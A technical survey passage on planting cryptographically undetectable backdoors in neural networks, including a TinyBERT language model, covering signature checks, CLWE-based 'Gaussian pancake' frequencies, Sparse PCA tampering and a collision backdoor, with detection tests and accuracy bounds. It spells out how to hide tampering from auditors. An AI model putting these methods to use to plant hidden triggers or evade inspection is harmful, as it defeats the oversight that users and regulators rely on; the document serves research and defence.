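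Disguising the check may make it harder to spot, but doesn't make it white-box undetectable. In *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, van Harskamp (2025) uses a version of TinyBERT, a small language model, that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. He first attaches a check for RSA signatures, a standard scheme. He acknowledges that anyone with the full model can easily find this check because it is a clearly separate function. He then builds a disguised version from a scheme called Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar, whose verification consists almost entirely of matrix operations, and turns the accompanying hash function into a neural network as well. This version looks more like an ordinary part of a model, but the examiner in the formal definition knows how the tamperer works and can look for these matrices. Goldwasser and colleagues propose a disguise based on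 lattice signatures and say they can't prove it undetectable either.

Van Harskamp uses a looser definition, calling a backdoor white-box undetectable if an observer with the weights but no key can't feasibly find a backdoored input. His plain RSA check would meet this definition, although he says it is easy to detect. An observer can tell that a backdoor exists without being able to find an input that triggers it. For accuracy, the difficulty of finding a triggering input is the more useful property, since it makes such inputs rare in ordinary data.

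### What implementations measured

Ngo and colleagues built the signature check for image classification. They hide a message and its signature in the least significant bits of an image's pixels, where people can't see the change. A verifier runs alongside ResNet-18, a widely used image network. They report the following accuracies on two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the Ed25519 signature scheme.

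| Model and images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, ordinary images | 92.26% | 80.11% |
| Clean model, images with a hidden signature | 92.29% | 80.11% |
| Backdoored model, signature in the wrong place | 92.29% | 80.11% |
| Backdoored model, signature in the right place | 0.80% | 1.03% |

The 0.03-point difference on CIFAR-10 comes from the images, not the backdoor, because the clean model's score changes by the same amount when the images contain a signature. Ngo and colleagues don't report the backdoored model's accuracy on images with nothing hidden in them in this experiment, but they do for a watermarking scheme with the same design, in which the owner uses the signature check to prove that a model is theirs. The watermarked model's accuracies on such images are 92.26% and 80.11%, identical to the clean model's.

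These measurements mostly confirm that the software works as designed. When the verifier rejects an input, the program returns the original network's output, so the scores have to match. Van Harskamp makes the same argument for TinyBERT and doesn't measure its clean accuracy. A test on tens of thousands of images also couldn't confirm that the two models disagree on only a negligible share of inputs, because it would probably miss a disagreement on one image in a million.

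The experiments are more informative about running time. In the formal definition, a black-box examiner sees only the model's outputs, but a real customer can also time them. Ngo and colleagues found that extracting the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18 itself, a figure they measured on ImageNet pictures with Dilithium2, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They timed activated inputs, but their algorithm extracts and checks a candidate signature for every image, so the delay would affect ordinary users too. In van Harskamp's tests, a batch of sentence pairs took 0.49 seconds with TinyBERT alone, 0.46 seconds with the RSA check and 3.24 seconds with a disguised version of that check. The plain check made no noticeable difference, but a customer who timed the model might well have become suspicious of the disguised one.

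The signature also has to fit into the input. An Ed25519 signature has 512 bits and fits easily in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values. A Dilithium2 signature has about 19,000 bits, so Ngo and colleagues could use it only with the larger ImageNet images. In van Harskamp's RSA version, the signature adds 256 characters to the end of the text, which a human reader would almost certainly notice.

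Lack of room is a serious obstacle to backdooring the bank's loan classifier, because the last three digits of a loan amount can hold only about ten bits. A ten-bit check would fire by accident on about one ordinary application in a thousand, which could lower accuracy by up to a tenth of a percentage point. An examiner would also expect to trigger it after about a thousand random queries. To make both the accuracy loss and the risk of detection negligible, the firm would need applications with several hundred bits that it could change unnoticed, such as scanned documents.

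## Random-feature backdoors that are hidden only from efficient tests

The signature check is easy to find in the weights because it adds units that an honest network doesn't have. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a backdoor that leaves the layers and the number of units unchanged. The firm trains the backdoored network in the same way and on the same data as an honest one, but draws the random numbers in the first layer from a different distribution. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient test of the weights can tell the two distributions apart, although a test with unlimited time can.

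The construction applies to random-feature learning, in which the first layer keeps its random weights and training adjusts only what comes after it.

### Random Fourier Features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced Random Fourier Features in 2007 as a fast way to learn curved boundaries between classes. If each loan application is a list x of d numbers, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw m random vectors g₁, …, gₘ, called frequencies. Each has d coordinates, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. Also draw m phases b₁, …, bₘ uniformly between 0 and 1.
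2. Turn x into m features φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)), where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product (multiply matching coordinates and add the results).
3. Train weights w₁, …, wₘ on labelled examples, and classify x by the sign of the score w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x).

The frequencies and phases never change after the first step. The backdoor works with any efficient training method in the third step, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

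Inputs that are close together have similar features. Averaging 2φ(x)φ(y) over all frequencies and phases gives exp(−2π²‖x − y‖²), a measure of similarity called the Gaussian kernel. It is 1 for identical inputs, 0.82 for inputs at distance 0.1, and 0.007 for inputs at distance 0.5. A linear classifier on the features therefore classifies a new application mostly by comparing it with similar ones in the training data.

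A network with finitely many features only approximates the kernel. To keep the error below t, Goldwasser and colleagues use a width m that grows slightly faster than d/t². With d = 100 inputs and t = 0.1, d/t² is already 10,000, so the features far outnumber the inputs.

### A hidden direction in the frequencies

The tamperer chooses a secret vector ω, which is the backdoor key, and draws frequencies for which ⟨g, ω⟩ is very close to a half-integer such as −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds ω to the input. This shifts each cosine by ⟨g, ω⟩ turns. Whole turns make no difference, and the remaining half turn reverses the sign:

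φ(x + ω) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + 2π⟨g, ω⟩) ≈ −φ(x).

Since every feature changes sign, so does the score, whatever weights the training produced.

For example, suppose the inputs are two-dimensional and the key is ω = (2, 2). The inner product ⟨g, ω⟩ is twice the sum of the coordinates of the frequency g, so that sum must be 0.25, 0.75, −0.25 and so on. The table shows three such frequencies and an honest one for the input x = (0.5, 0.2).

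| Frequency g | Phase b | ⟨g, ω⟩ | Feature at x | Feature at x + ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.15) | 0.10 | 1.5 | −0.905 | 0.905 |
| (−0.40, 0.65) | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| (1.10, −1.35) | 0.85 | −0.5 | 0.685 | −0.685 |
| (0.60, 0.30), honest | 0.10 | 1.8 | −0.969 | −0.063 |

If training gives the three tampered features the weights 1, −2 and 3, the score is 0.90 at x and −0.90 at x + ω. The honest feature also changes when ω is added, but its new value is not the negative of its old one.

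On a plot, the tampered frequencies lie on parallel lines 0.35 apart. With more inputs, they form thin parallel layers, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". When the frequencies are projected onto almost any direction other than ω, the layers overlap and the distribution looks like an ordinary Gaussian.

Because the layers have a small thickness, ⟨g, ω⟩ can differ from a half-integer by some small δ. The backdoor then changes each activated feature to within 2πδ of its negative. If the squares of the trained weights add up to 1, the score ends up within 2πδ√m of its negative. This bound is about 0.0006 for 10,000 features and δ = 0.000001. An input whose score is closer to zero than that might not flip. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that training gives every valid input a score whose absolute value is at least one over some fixed power of m. The assumption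 doesn't require accuracy, so the score may still have the wrong sign.

The key can alter only some of the input coordinates. For any fixed whole number c, the tamperer can choose d^(1/c) of the d coordinates at random, plant the layers there and fill the rest with samples from an ordinary normal distribution. With a million inputs and c = 3, the key alters 100 coordinates and has length 20. But detecting the backdoor is then only as hard as a lattice problem in 100 dimensions.

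A bank that demands a cryptographic proof of correct training on the bank's data could still receive a backdoored network, because the firm can plant the backdoor while following the training procedure exactly. To prevent this, the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, or the bank would have to supply them.

### The theorem and its assumption

The frequencies are hard to recognise because of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced in 2021. The tester receives many pairs (y, z). In each pair, y is a standard normal vector and

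z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret vector of length 1, γ determines how quickly the pattern repeats, and e is a small normal error with standard deviation β. The tester has to distinguish these pairs from ones in which z is uniformly random and unrelated to y. If we keep only the vectors y whose z is close to ½, we get the tampered frequencies, with the key ω = γs.

Bruna and her colleagues proved that CLWE is hard if γ is at least 2√d, β is at least one over some polynomial, and quantum computers can't efficiently approximate the shortest vectors of every lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). Goldwasser and colleagues derive their theorem from this result. For every data distribution and every fixed c, the key holder can flip the label by changing at most d^(1/c) coordinates, with a step of length 2d^(1/(2c)). If at least one of two standard lattice problems is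 hard for quantum computers, no polynomial-time test that reads all the weights has more than a negligible advantage.

All m frequencies in a network share the same key. One frequency reveals almost nothing about the key, but several hundred together may determine it completely, so we need to assume that the tampered frequencies are hard to recognise together, not just individually. The CLWE assumption covers the whole first layer because it allows the tester to have polynomially many pairs with the same secret.

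Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures*, later put the assumption on firmer ground. They start from ordinary Learning With Errors (LWE), in which the tester receives vectors a of whole numbers modulo q together with b = ⟨a, s⟩ plus a small error, also modulo q, and has to tell b from a random number. Four steps turn LWE samples into CLWE samples:

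1. Add a little normal noise to b, so that its error is continuous.
2. Add a little normal noise to a, so that its coordinates spread evenly over a continuous range.
3. Replace each coordinate, after rescaling, with a normally distributed number that has the same fractional part.
4. Scale the secret to length 1 and rotate it at random.

The third step preserves the pattern because the secret consists of whole numbers. Adding a whole number to a coordinate therefore changes the inner product by a whole number, which is 0 modulo 1.

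The conversion keeps the number of samples and the dimension, and changes a tester's advantage by at most a negligible amount. LWE is central to the US standards institute NIST's work on encryption that resists quantum computers, so an efficient test for the tampered frequencies would also be an attack on widely studied cryptography. The reduction also removes the need for a quantum argument, because earlier researchers had already linked LWE to lattice problems without one, though only for lattices of about √d dimensions.

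Gupte and colleagues also show that the key can be shorter and alter fewer coordinates. If LWE is hard even for algorithms that run in almost exponential time, the key's length needs to grow only slightly faster than the square root of log d.

### Exhaustive search and exact frequencies

A tester with unlimited time can search exhaustively for the key. Suppose a network has 100 inputs and 500 features, the key ω has length 20, and ⟨g, ω⟩ is within 0.0005 of a half-integer for every feature's frequency g. By a standard covering argument, the tester can list fewer than 10⁶²¹ candidate keys and be sure that at least one is almost equal to ω. For each candidate, the tester checks whether its inner products with all 500 frequencies are within 0.001 of a half-integer.

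In a backdoored network, the candidate next to ω passes all 500 checks. In an honest network, each inner product passes with probability 0.002, so a candidate passes all 500 with probability 0.002⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁴⁹. Even with 10⁶²¹ candidates, the chance that any passes is below 10⁻⁷²⁷. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is therefore almost exactly 1.

The search becomes reliable at somewhat more than 230 features in this example. In general, the number of candidates grows exponentially with d, while the chance that a wrong candidate passes shrinks exponentially with m, so the search succeeds once the features sufficiently outnumber the inputs. Random Fourier Features need such widths anyway to approximate the kernel. Statistical closeness therefore gives no useful bound on accuracy, and the guarantee holds only because nobody can check 10⁶²¹ candidates.

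The tester has fewer candidates to check if the key is sparse. Gupte and colleagues use sparse secrets whose nonzero entries are all 1 or −1 before scaling. With 10,000 inputs and ten nonzero entries, there are about 3 × 10³⁶ such secrets. With three nonzero entries there are only 1.3 trillion, few enough for a computer to check them all. A firm that alters fewer numbers in loan applications to make its changes less conspicuous may therefore make the backdoor easier to find.

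The thickness of the layers also matters. If every ⟨g, ω⟩ were exactly a half-integer, the backdoor would work perfectly, but an efficient test could find it. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers the hidden direction from d + 1 exact samples (101 frequencies for 100 inputs), except with a probability exponentially small in d. The algorithm uses LLL, a standard method for finding fairly short vectors in a lattice.

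LLL's guarantee allows it to return vectors exponentially longer than the shortest ones, so it should tolerate errors that are exponentially small in d but not errors as large as one over a polynomial. The theorem requires the larger errors, so the tamperer must make the layers thin enough for the label to flip reliably, but not so thin that LLL works.

### Random ReLU features and Sparse PCA

Goldwasser and colleagues give a second version for networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is max(0, ⟨g, x⟩) for a random vector g. The network averages the m features and outputs "approve" if the average exceeds a threshold τ. In the basic version, training sets only τ.

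An honest trainer draws g from the standard normal distribution. The tamperer instead draws g with extra variance θ along a secret direction ν, a unit vector with only k nonzero entries. Detecting this extra variance is the Sparse PCA detection problem, whose computational difficulty Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet studied in 2013. To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds λν to the input, where λ is larger than 1/θ.

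For an ordinary input of length 1, the average feature is about 0.40. Suppose θ = 1, λ = 2 and the input is at right angles to ν. Activating the input raises the average to about 1.20, which exceeds a threshold of 1. Part of this increase would occur without tampering, because longer inputs produce larger features. The same step would raise the average in an honest network to 0.89. The backdoor can only change refusals to approvals.

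θ can't stay constant as the network grows if the tampering is to remain hidden, although Goldwasser and colleagues state that it is undetectable if m is proportional to d, k is below √d and θ is at most some constant. At least one coordinate of the tampered vectors has a variance of 1 + θ/k or more. With d = m = 10,000, k = 10 and θ = 1, that variance is at least 1.1. Its estimate from 10,000 vectors has a standard error of about 0.014, which puts the coordinate at least seven standard errors above the untampered variance of 1. To hide it, the tamperer needs a smaller θ and therefore a longer step.

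Even a smaller θ is detectable from the sum of all the squared first-layer weights. Tampering raises this sum by mθ on average, while its standard deviation without tampering is about √(2md). For small θ, a tester who flags networks with a large sum has an advantage of roughly 0.28 × θ√(m/d). If m is proportional to d, this advantage is negligible only if θ is negligible. A negligible θ would require an activation step longer than any polynomial in d, which no realistic input allows.

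The table compares three tests on a network with a million inputs, a million features, a key with 500 nonzero entries of equal magnitude, and θ = 0.3.

| Test | Quantities to check | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each coordinate | a million | close to none |
| Sum of all squared weights | one | about 8% |
| Variance along every possible key | about 10²⁰¹⁶ | almost 100% |

Backdoored networks are again statistically far from honest ones, but the backdoor is hard to detect efficiently. Unlike with the cosine networks, a test that takes a fraction of a second per million weights can distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones with an 8% advantage.

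The underlying assumption has the same limitation. Researchers derive the hardness of Sparse PCA from the planted clique problem, in which a tester must decide whether someone has connected a group of k nodes to one another in a random graph. They conjecture that no efficient test is reliable when k is much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes. But planting the group adds edges, so counting edges gives a small advantage, about 0.3% for a group of 100 in a graph of a million nodes. This advantage vanishes as the graph grows but isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, so a proof that starts from this problem can show only that a tester's advantage vanishes.

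The tampered cosine frequencies have no comparable flaw, because the layers are so closely spaced that the variance along ω is almost exactly the same as in an honest network. With 100 inputs and a key of length 20, the two variances differ by less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, so detectors that look for directions with unusual variance don't find the tampering.

### How much accuracy the theorems guarantee

Neither theorem separately bounds the loss of accuracy, so any guarantee has to come from applying undetectability to the test with one labelled example. The average loss is then at most negligible under CLWE and at most vanishing under Sparse PCA. For the ReLU network in the table, indistinguishability alone cannot bound the loss below eight percentage points, because an efficient test already has that much advantage.

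The real loss may be much smaller. The test that sums squared weights never runs the network on an application, so its success doesn't imply that the network makes more mistakes. If a future algorithm solved CLWE, the proof that backdoored cosine networks are accurate would no longer hold, but the networks' outputs would not change.

We can also expect honest and tampered cosine networks to be equally accurate for a more direct reason, which doesn't depend on any problem being hard. Averaging over tampered frequencies instead of honest ones gives the same Gaussian kernel plus copies of it centred on the nonzero multiples of ω, with alternating signs. The similarity of two applications therefore changes noticeably only if their difference is within about half a unit of one of these multiples. The tamperer draws ω at random without looking at the data, and in a space of many dimensions, two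 ordinary applications will almost never differ by such a vector.

A very wide backdoored network should therefore learn nearly the same classifier as an honest one from the same data. This argument doesn't prove the same for networks of practical width, where the similarities also contain random errors. It could also fail with few inputs, because differences between applications are then more likely to fall near a multiple of ω.

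Undetectability doesn't make the honest network robust. Goldwasser and colleagues cite evidence that networks with random first layers resist adversarial attacks. But Bogdanov and colleagues credit Sam Gunn and Miranda Christ with observing that one can generate stronger adversarial examples in the CLWE construction than the backdoor provides.

The theorems also do not show that the backdoor survives further training. If the bank retrains only the last layer, the frequencies stay the same, so the key still flips the sign of every feature. If the bank also adjusts the frequencies, small changes can disable the key. For example, with a key of length 20, moving a frequency by 0.0125 along the key's direction shifts ⟨g, ω⟩ by 0.25, so the activated feature is no longer the negative of the original. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a tamperer could prevent this.

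The accuracy guarantee is more durable than the backdoor, because it survives any efficient further training that doesn't use the key.

### Measured accuracy

Van Harskamp implemented both constructions and trained the networks to decide whether a point lies inside a circle. He reports average accuracies over ten runs with 2,000 inputs.

| Network and inputs | Cosine features | ReLU features |
|---|---|---|
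| Honest network, ordinary inputs | 99.36% | 54.62% |
| Backdoored network, ordinary inputs | 99.31% | 52.83% |
| Backdoored network, key added to inputs | 6.62% | 45.30% |
| Backdoored network, random noise added to inputs | 50.19% | 43.38% |

The cosine networks differ by 0.05 percentage points, or one input in 2,000. Even if each run used 2,000 fresh inputs, sampling variation alone would produce a typical difference of about 0.08 points. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the backdoor reduces clean-task performance, but it could easily have missed a drop of 0.1 points.

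Adding the key makes the cosine network wrong on more than 93% of inputs, because only the key reverses all the features. Adding large random noise makes the network no better than guessing. This agrees with the kernel calculation, in which inputs more than about half a unit apart have practically unrelated features.

The 1.79-point gap between the ReLU networks is harder to interpret. If each run uses fresh inputs, the choice of inputs alone would typically produce a difference of about half a point, so the gap looks too large to be explained by sampling. But the networks also start from different random weights, and van Harskamp doesn't report how much accuracy varied between runs or how wide the networks were. Even a real gap at one network size wouldn't contradict a theorem that guarantees only a vanishing advantage.

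The honest ReLU network is also a poor baseline for measuring a loss of accuracy, because it is right only 54.62% of the time. Van Harskamp calls the model borderline unusable. Random noise lowered its accuracy slightly more than the key did, so the experiment doesn't show that the backdoor worked.

The experiments don't test undetectability either. Van Harskamp describes the circle task as two-dimensional, and a program can quickly search all directions in a plane.

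His method of drawing the cosine frequencies also differs slightly from the one in the theorem. Waiting for random vectors to land in the thin layers takes too long, so he draws ordinary normal vectors and shifts each one to the nearest layer. This rounding increases the variance along the key by about one twelfth of the squared distance between layers. A tester with enough frequencies could detect the increase efficiently, so the theorem doesn't cover networks made this way, even though their clean accuracy was almost the same.

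## A backdoor whose weights are statistically close to honest ones

An exhaustive search of the weights would expose the cosine and ReLU backdoors. In a July 2026 paper, Bogdanov and colleagues plant a backdoor that even a tester with unlimited time can't reliably detect. Like Goldwasser and colleagues, they tamper only with the random numbers in a frozen first layer. Their key lets its holder find collisions (different inputs with almost the same output), but not flip a label.

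### Three constraints on the network

The construction applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n inputs by an m-by-n matrix A of independent standard normal numbers. It compresses the input, so m is smaller than n, and training never changes it.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances much. For some constants α and β, moving the first layer's output by a distance t moves the network's output by at least αt and at most βt.
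- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

A random compressing layer is a reasonable design because, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, it approximately preserves the distances between points in any fixed, moderately large set. The second condition holds if the later weight matrices don't flatten any direction and the network uses the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. In *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture on the construction, Vafa (2026) adds that the construction sets no hard limit on depth.

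The third condition keeps the key holder's power from being available to everyone. Since A has fewer rows than columns, it sends some directions to exactly zero, and anyone can find them with linear algebra. If inputs could be arbitrary real numbers, any user could move an input along such a direction without changing the output. But once the direction is rounded to whole numbers, A generally no longer sends it to zero. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, show that a rounded vector with entries between −B and B still shrinks under A, but only by a factor of about B, up to a logarithmic factor.

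Only the first condition matters for accuracy. If the tampered matrix is close to an honest one, then by the data processing inequality the trained models are at least as close, whatever the later layers and inputs are. The other two conditions are used to prove that outsiders can't do what the key holder can. The accuracy bound would still cover a loan classifier that outputs only "approve" or "refuse", even though such a classifier violates the second condition by mapping many different applications to the same answer.

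### Choosing the key before the weights

The backdoor key is a vector z of n signs, each 1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. For a single row of A, this means that z splits the row's numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums. With m rows, the same split has to balance every row. Finding a very good split for given rows is hard, but adjusting rows to suit a given split is easy, so the tamperer chooses the split first:

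1. Toss n fair coins to choose z.
2. Draw a small target b for each row. In an honest matrix, the inner product ⟨a, z⟩ of a row a with z is normal with standard deviation √n. The tamperer draws b from this distribution restricted to values between −κ√n and κ√n, where κ is tiny.
3. Draw an ordinary normal row g and shift it along z until its inner product with z equals b. The result is a = g − ((⟨g, z⟩ − b)/n) z.

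For example, let n = 4, z = (1, −1, 1, 1), b = 0 and g = (0.8, −0.3, 1.1, −0.5). The inner product of g and z is 1.7, so the tamperer moves each entry of g by 1.7/4 = 0.425 and gets a = (0.375, 0.125, 0.675, −0.925). The three entries of a where z is 1 add up to 0.125, which equals the entry where z is −1.

A typical shift is 1/√n per weight, which is 0.036 for n = 784 and 0.001 for n = 1,000,000. The weights have a standard deviation of 1.

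### Counting solutions

The tampered matrix as a whole does not look exactly normal, even though each of its rows is a normal row that happens to be nearly orthogonal to a random sign vector. Call a sign vector z a solution of A if its inner products with all m rows of A lie between −κ√n and κ√n, and let N(A) be the number of solutions. Some matrices have more solutions than others, and the sampler produces matrices with many solutions more often than honest sampling would.

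A toy case with four sign vectors and four equally likely matrices illustrates this. Suppose the matrices have 1, 2, 2 and 3 solutions, and each sign vector is a solution of exactly two matrices. The tamperer picks a sign vector at random and then one of its two matrices, so there are eight equally likely outcomes. The matrix with one solution now has probability 1/8 and the matrix with three solutions has probability 3/8, instead of 1/4 each. The other two stay at 1/4, so the total variation distance between the tampered and original distributions is 1/8.

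Likewise, each sign vector is a solution for the same fraction of normal matrices, so summing over all sign vectors counts each matrix once per solution. The density of the tampered matrices is therefore the normal density multiplied by N(A) and divided by the average of N. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) use the same formula in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron* for matrices of random signs, which they study as a simple model of a neural network.

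If every matrix A had the same number of solutions N(A), tampered matrices would have exactly the same distribution as honest ones. In general, the total variation distance between the two distributions is half the average of |N(A)/N̄ − 1| over honest matrices, where N̄ is the average of N(A). This distance is at most half the standard deviation of N(A)/N̄, so the proof only has to show that N(A) varies little relative to N̄.

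Bogdanov and colleagues find the variance of N by counting pairs of solutions. For two sign vectors x and y, let ρ be their inner product divided by n, so ρ is 0 for orthogonal vectors and 1 for identical ones. If x balances a row, y is more likely to balance it too, by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − ρ²). Over m independent rows, the factor is at most (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2).

For two random sign vectors, ρ² is about 1/n on average, which makes the factor about 1 + m/(2n). The relative variance of N is therefore about m/(2n), and its relative standard deviation is about √(m/(2n)). The variation comes from the almost orthogonal pairs because there are so many of them, which the paper presents as somewhat surprising. Nearly identical vectors have much larger factors, but they are so rare that they contribute almost nothing.

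The theorem bounds the total variation distance by a term of order √((m/n) log(n/m)) plus a term that shrinks exponentially with m. It requires κ to be at least a constant times 2^(−n/m). There are 2ⁿ sign vectors, and each is a solution with probability about (0.8κ)^m, so if κ were much smaller, an honest matrix would usually have no solution, and a tester with unlimited time could recognise a tampered matrix by finding one.

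The distance tends to zero only if m/n does. When m is a fixed fraction of n, Abbe and colleagues' result for random signs gives a weaker guarantee: below a certain ratio of m to n, if the probability of an event tends to zero for honest matrices, it also tends to zero for matrices with a planted solution, and vice versa. No test can then tell the two apart almost every time, but a test may still do substantially better than chance.

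### A fast test and what it detects

Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that the distance is about this large. Their test adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. In an honest matrix, this sum has mean mn and standard deviation √(2mn). Making a row nearly orthogonal to z removes its component in that direction, which lowers the row's expected sum of squares by almost exactly 1. Over all m rows, the expected total falls by about m, or √(m/(2n)) standard deviations. Flagging every matrix with a sum below mn − m/2 therefore gives an advantage of about 0.28√(m/n).

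This is nearly the same test as the one for the backdoored ReLU networks, except that tampering with those networks raises the sum. Reducing the test's advantage to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would require about 10⁵⁹ inputs for every row of the matrix. The CLWE construction, by contrast, keeps every efficient test's advantage negligible if the lattice assumption holds.

Two examples show how large these quantities are. The first has the 784 inputs of a small greyscale image. The upper bounds come from putting the numbers into the pair count, because the theorem leaves out the constants. They assume κ is large enough for honest matrices to have many solutions.

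| | n = 784, m = 28 | n = 1,000,000, m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| √(m/n), the theorem's rate without constants and logarithms | 18.9% | 3.2% |
| Upper bound on the total variation distance | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Shift in the sum of squares, in standard deviations | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Advantage of the sum-of-squares test | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Models needed for that test to be right 90% of the time | about 370 | about 13,000 |

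Average clean-task accuracy can fall by no more than the upper bound. If honest networks of the smaller kind are right 89% of the time, the backdoored ones are right at least 82.2% of the time on average. The guarantee holds for every tester and every property of the model, but it still allows a loss of 6.8 percentage points, which a bank would care about. The larger network could lose at most about one percentage point.

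No cleverer test could do much better. The sum-of-squares test has an advantage of 5.3% on the smaller network, and the best possible test has at most 6.8%. Sah and Sawhney (2023), in *Distribution of the threshold for the symmetric perceptron*, help to explain why the two are so close. They find that the number of solutions varies more for normal matrices than for matrices of random signs, and trace the difference to the squared entries, which are constant when every entry is 1 or −1. If m/n and κ are small, their formula and Abbe and colleagues' formula give relative standard deviations of about √(m/(2n)) and m/(2n) respectively. Nearly all of the detectable difference would then lie in the sum of squares. (Both formulas are for a fixed κ, whereas the backdoor's κ shrinks as the network grows, so this is an extrapolation.)

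A tamperer could probably exploit this by rescaling each row so that its length follows the honest distribution. The row would stay nearly orthogonal to z, and the sum of squares would no longer help detect the tampering. The same formulas suggest that the distance would fall to about 0.2m/n, or 0.7% and 0.02% in the two examples. This would be a different construction and would need its own proof.

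### How many models reveal the tampering

A regulator who collects many networks from the same firm can add up their sums of squares. With q networks, the shift is √q times as large as with one, which gives the last row of the table. The regulator would be right 90% of the time with about 13n/m networks. To catch 90% of dishonest firms while accusing at most one honest firm in a thousand, the regulator would need about 38n/m networks, or roughly 1,100 and 38,000.

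A different test could reduce these numbers only by a constant factor. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) states the general rule that the number of samples needed to tell two distributions apart is proportional to one over their squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how much they differ. Here the squared distance is of order m/n. The rule applies when the two kinds of error are equally serious. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) extends it to cases like the regulator's, where false accusations must be rarer than missed detections.

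All of this assumes that the firm draws a new key for each network. If it used the same z in 28 of the smaller networks, their first layers would have 784 rows in total, all nearly orthogonal to z. In 784 dimensions, that practically determines z, so a regulator could find it by ordinary linear algebra.

### Why the real loss may be much smaller

The bound treats every difference between the weights as potentially ruinous to the network. In the smaller example, the sum-of-squares test detects that the squared weights add up to 21,924 on average instead of 21,952. This shrinks the first layer's output by less than 0.1%, and training can adjust the later layers to compensate.

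The tampering doesn't make the first layer discard more information. With 784 inputs and 28 rows, the honest and backdoored layers both send 756 independent directions to zero, but in the backdoored layer z is almost exactly one of them. For an input unrelated to z, this direction accounts for about 1/784 of the input's squared length.

These two observations make a loss anywhere near 6.8 points hard to believe, though neither proves that the accuracies are equal. The tamperer also chooses z at random, without looking at the data, so z is unlikely to be a direction that matters for the task.

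### What the key holder can do

To use the backdoor, the key holder adds z to an input x, which raises or lowers every coordinate by one and changes the first layer's output from Ax to Ax + Az. In the smaller example, let κ be 2.5 × 2⁻²⁸, or about one hundred-millionth. Adding a random sign vector would typically move the first layer's output by about 148, while adding z moves it by at most 0.0000014. The later layers can multiply this distance by at most β, so the network's final output barely changes.

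The key holder can change the input more by adding a multiple of z, but the output then moves proportionally more. If a bank scored loan applications with such a network, the key holder could raise or lower every number in an approved application by 1,000 and keep practically the same score. The key wouldn't help a rejected applicant, because the altered application would get the same low score. A collision could do more harm in a system that compares embeddings (lists of numbers meant to be similar for similar inputs), for instance by making two very different images match.

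This backdoor therefore doesn't meet the definition by Goldwasser and colleagues, which requires the activated input to change the label. Their kind of backdoor makes the network too sensitive to a small change in the input, whereas this one makes it too insensitive to a large change.

Honest networks have the same weakness. With the κ above, an honest 28-by-784 matrix has about 250 million solutions on average, any of which would work as a key. But they are hidden among about 10²³⁶ sign vectors, and the tamperer's only advantage over an honest trainer, who doesn't know any of the solutions, is knowing one.

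A tester with unlimited time could list every solution for a suspicious matrix and still not know whether somebody had planted one. In the CLWE construction, by contrast, finding a key proves tampering, because honest networks almost never have one.

The trainer could also use this knowledge to prove authorship. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the trainer reveal z, so that anyone can run the network on all zeros and on z and check that the two outputs are almost equal. Nobody else could efficiently produce such a vector. The proof works only once, because everybody knows z after it is revealed. Using the backdoor has the same drawback, because subtracting the original input from the altered one reveals the key.

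### Backdoor strength

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the key holder's advantage over others by the backdoor strength δ₁/δ₀. The key holder can always produce two inputs whose outputs are within δ₀ of each other. No efficient outsider who reads all the weights can find two inputs whose outputs are within δ₁, except with negligible probability. A strength of one million means that the key holder can get two outputs at least a million times closer together than an efficient outsider can. The backdoor is meaningful only if the strength exceeds 1.

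The hardness of lattice problems limits what outsiders can do. If an outsider finds two inputs with nearly equal outputs, the first layer's outputs must also be nearly equal, because the later layers don't shrink distances much. The difference between the inputs is then a whole-number vector that A maps close to zero. By the Rényi bound, an efficient method for finding such vectors for tampered matrices would also work on honest ones with non-negligible probability. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, show that finding such vectors with ±1 entries is as hard as approximating the shortest vectors of lattices in the worst case.

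Efficient methods can find weak collisions. The best known ones reach a κ of order √(m/n), about 0.19 for the smaller network. The hardness proof applies only below about 1/√n, or 0.036, and nobody knows whether efficient methods exist for values between the two. The tamperer's κ of one hundred-millionth is far below both.

For a network with d layers, the theorem guarantees a strength of order

α^d × 2^(n/m) / (√n × m^(1/2 + ε) × γ^(d−1)).

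In this formula, α is the slope of the leaky ReLU for negative inputs, ε is any fixed positive number, and γ limits how unevenly a later weight matrix may stretch different directions. A high compression ratio n/m greatly helps the tamperer, but each additional layer reduces that advantage by a factor of γ/α.

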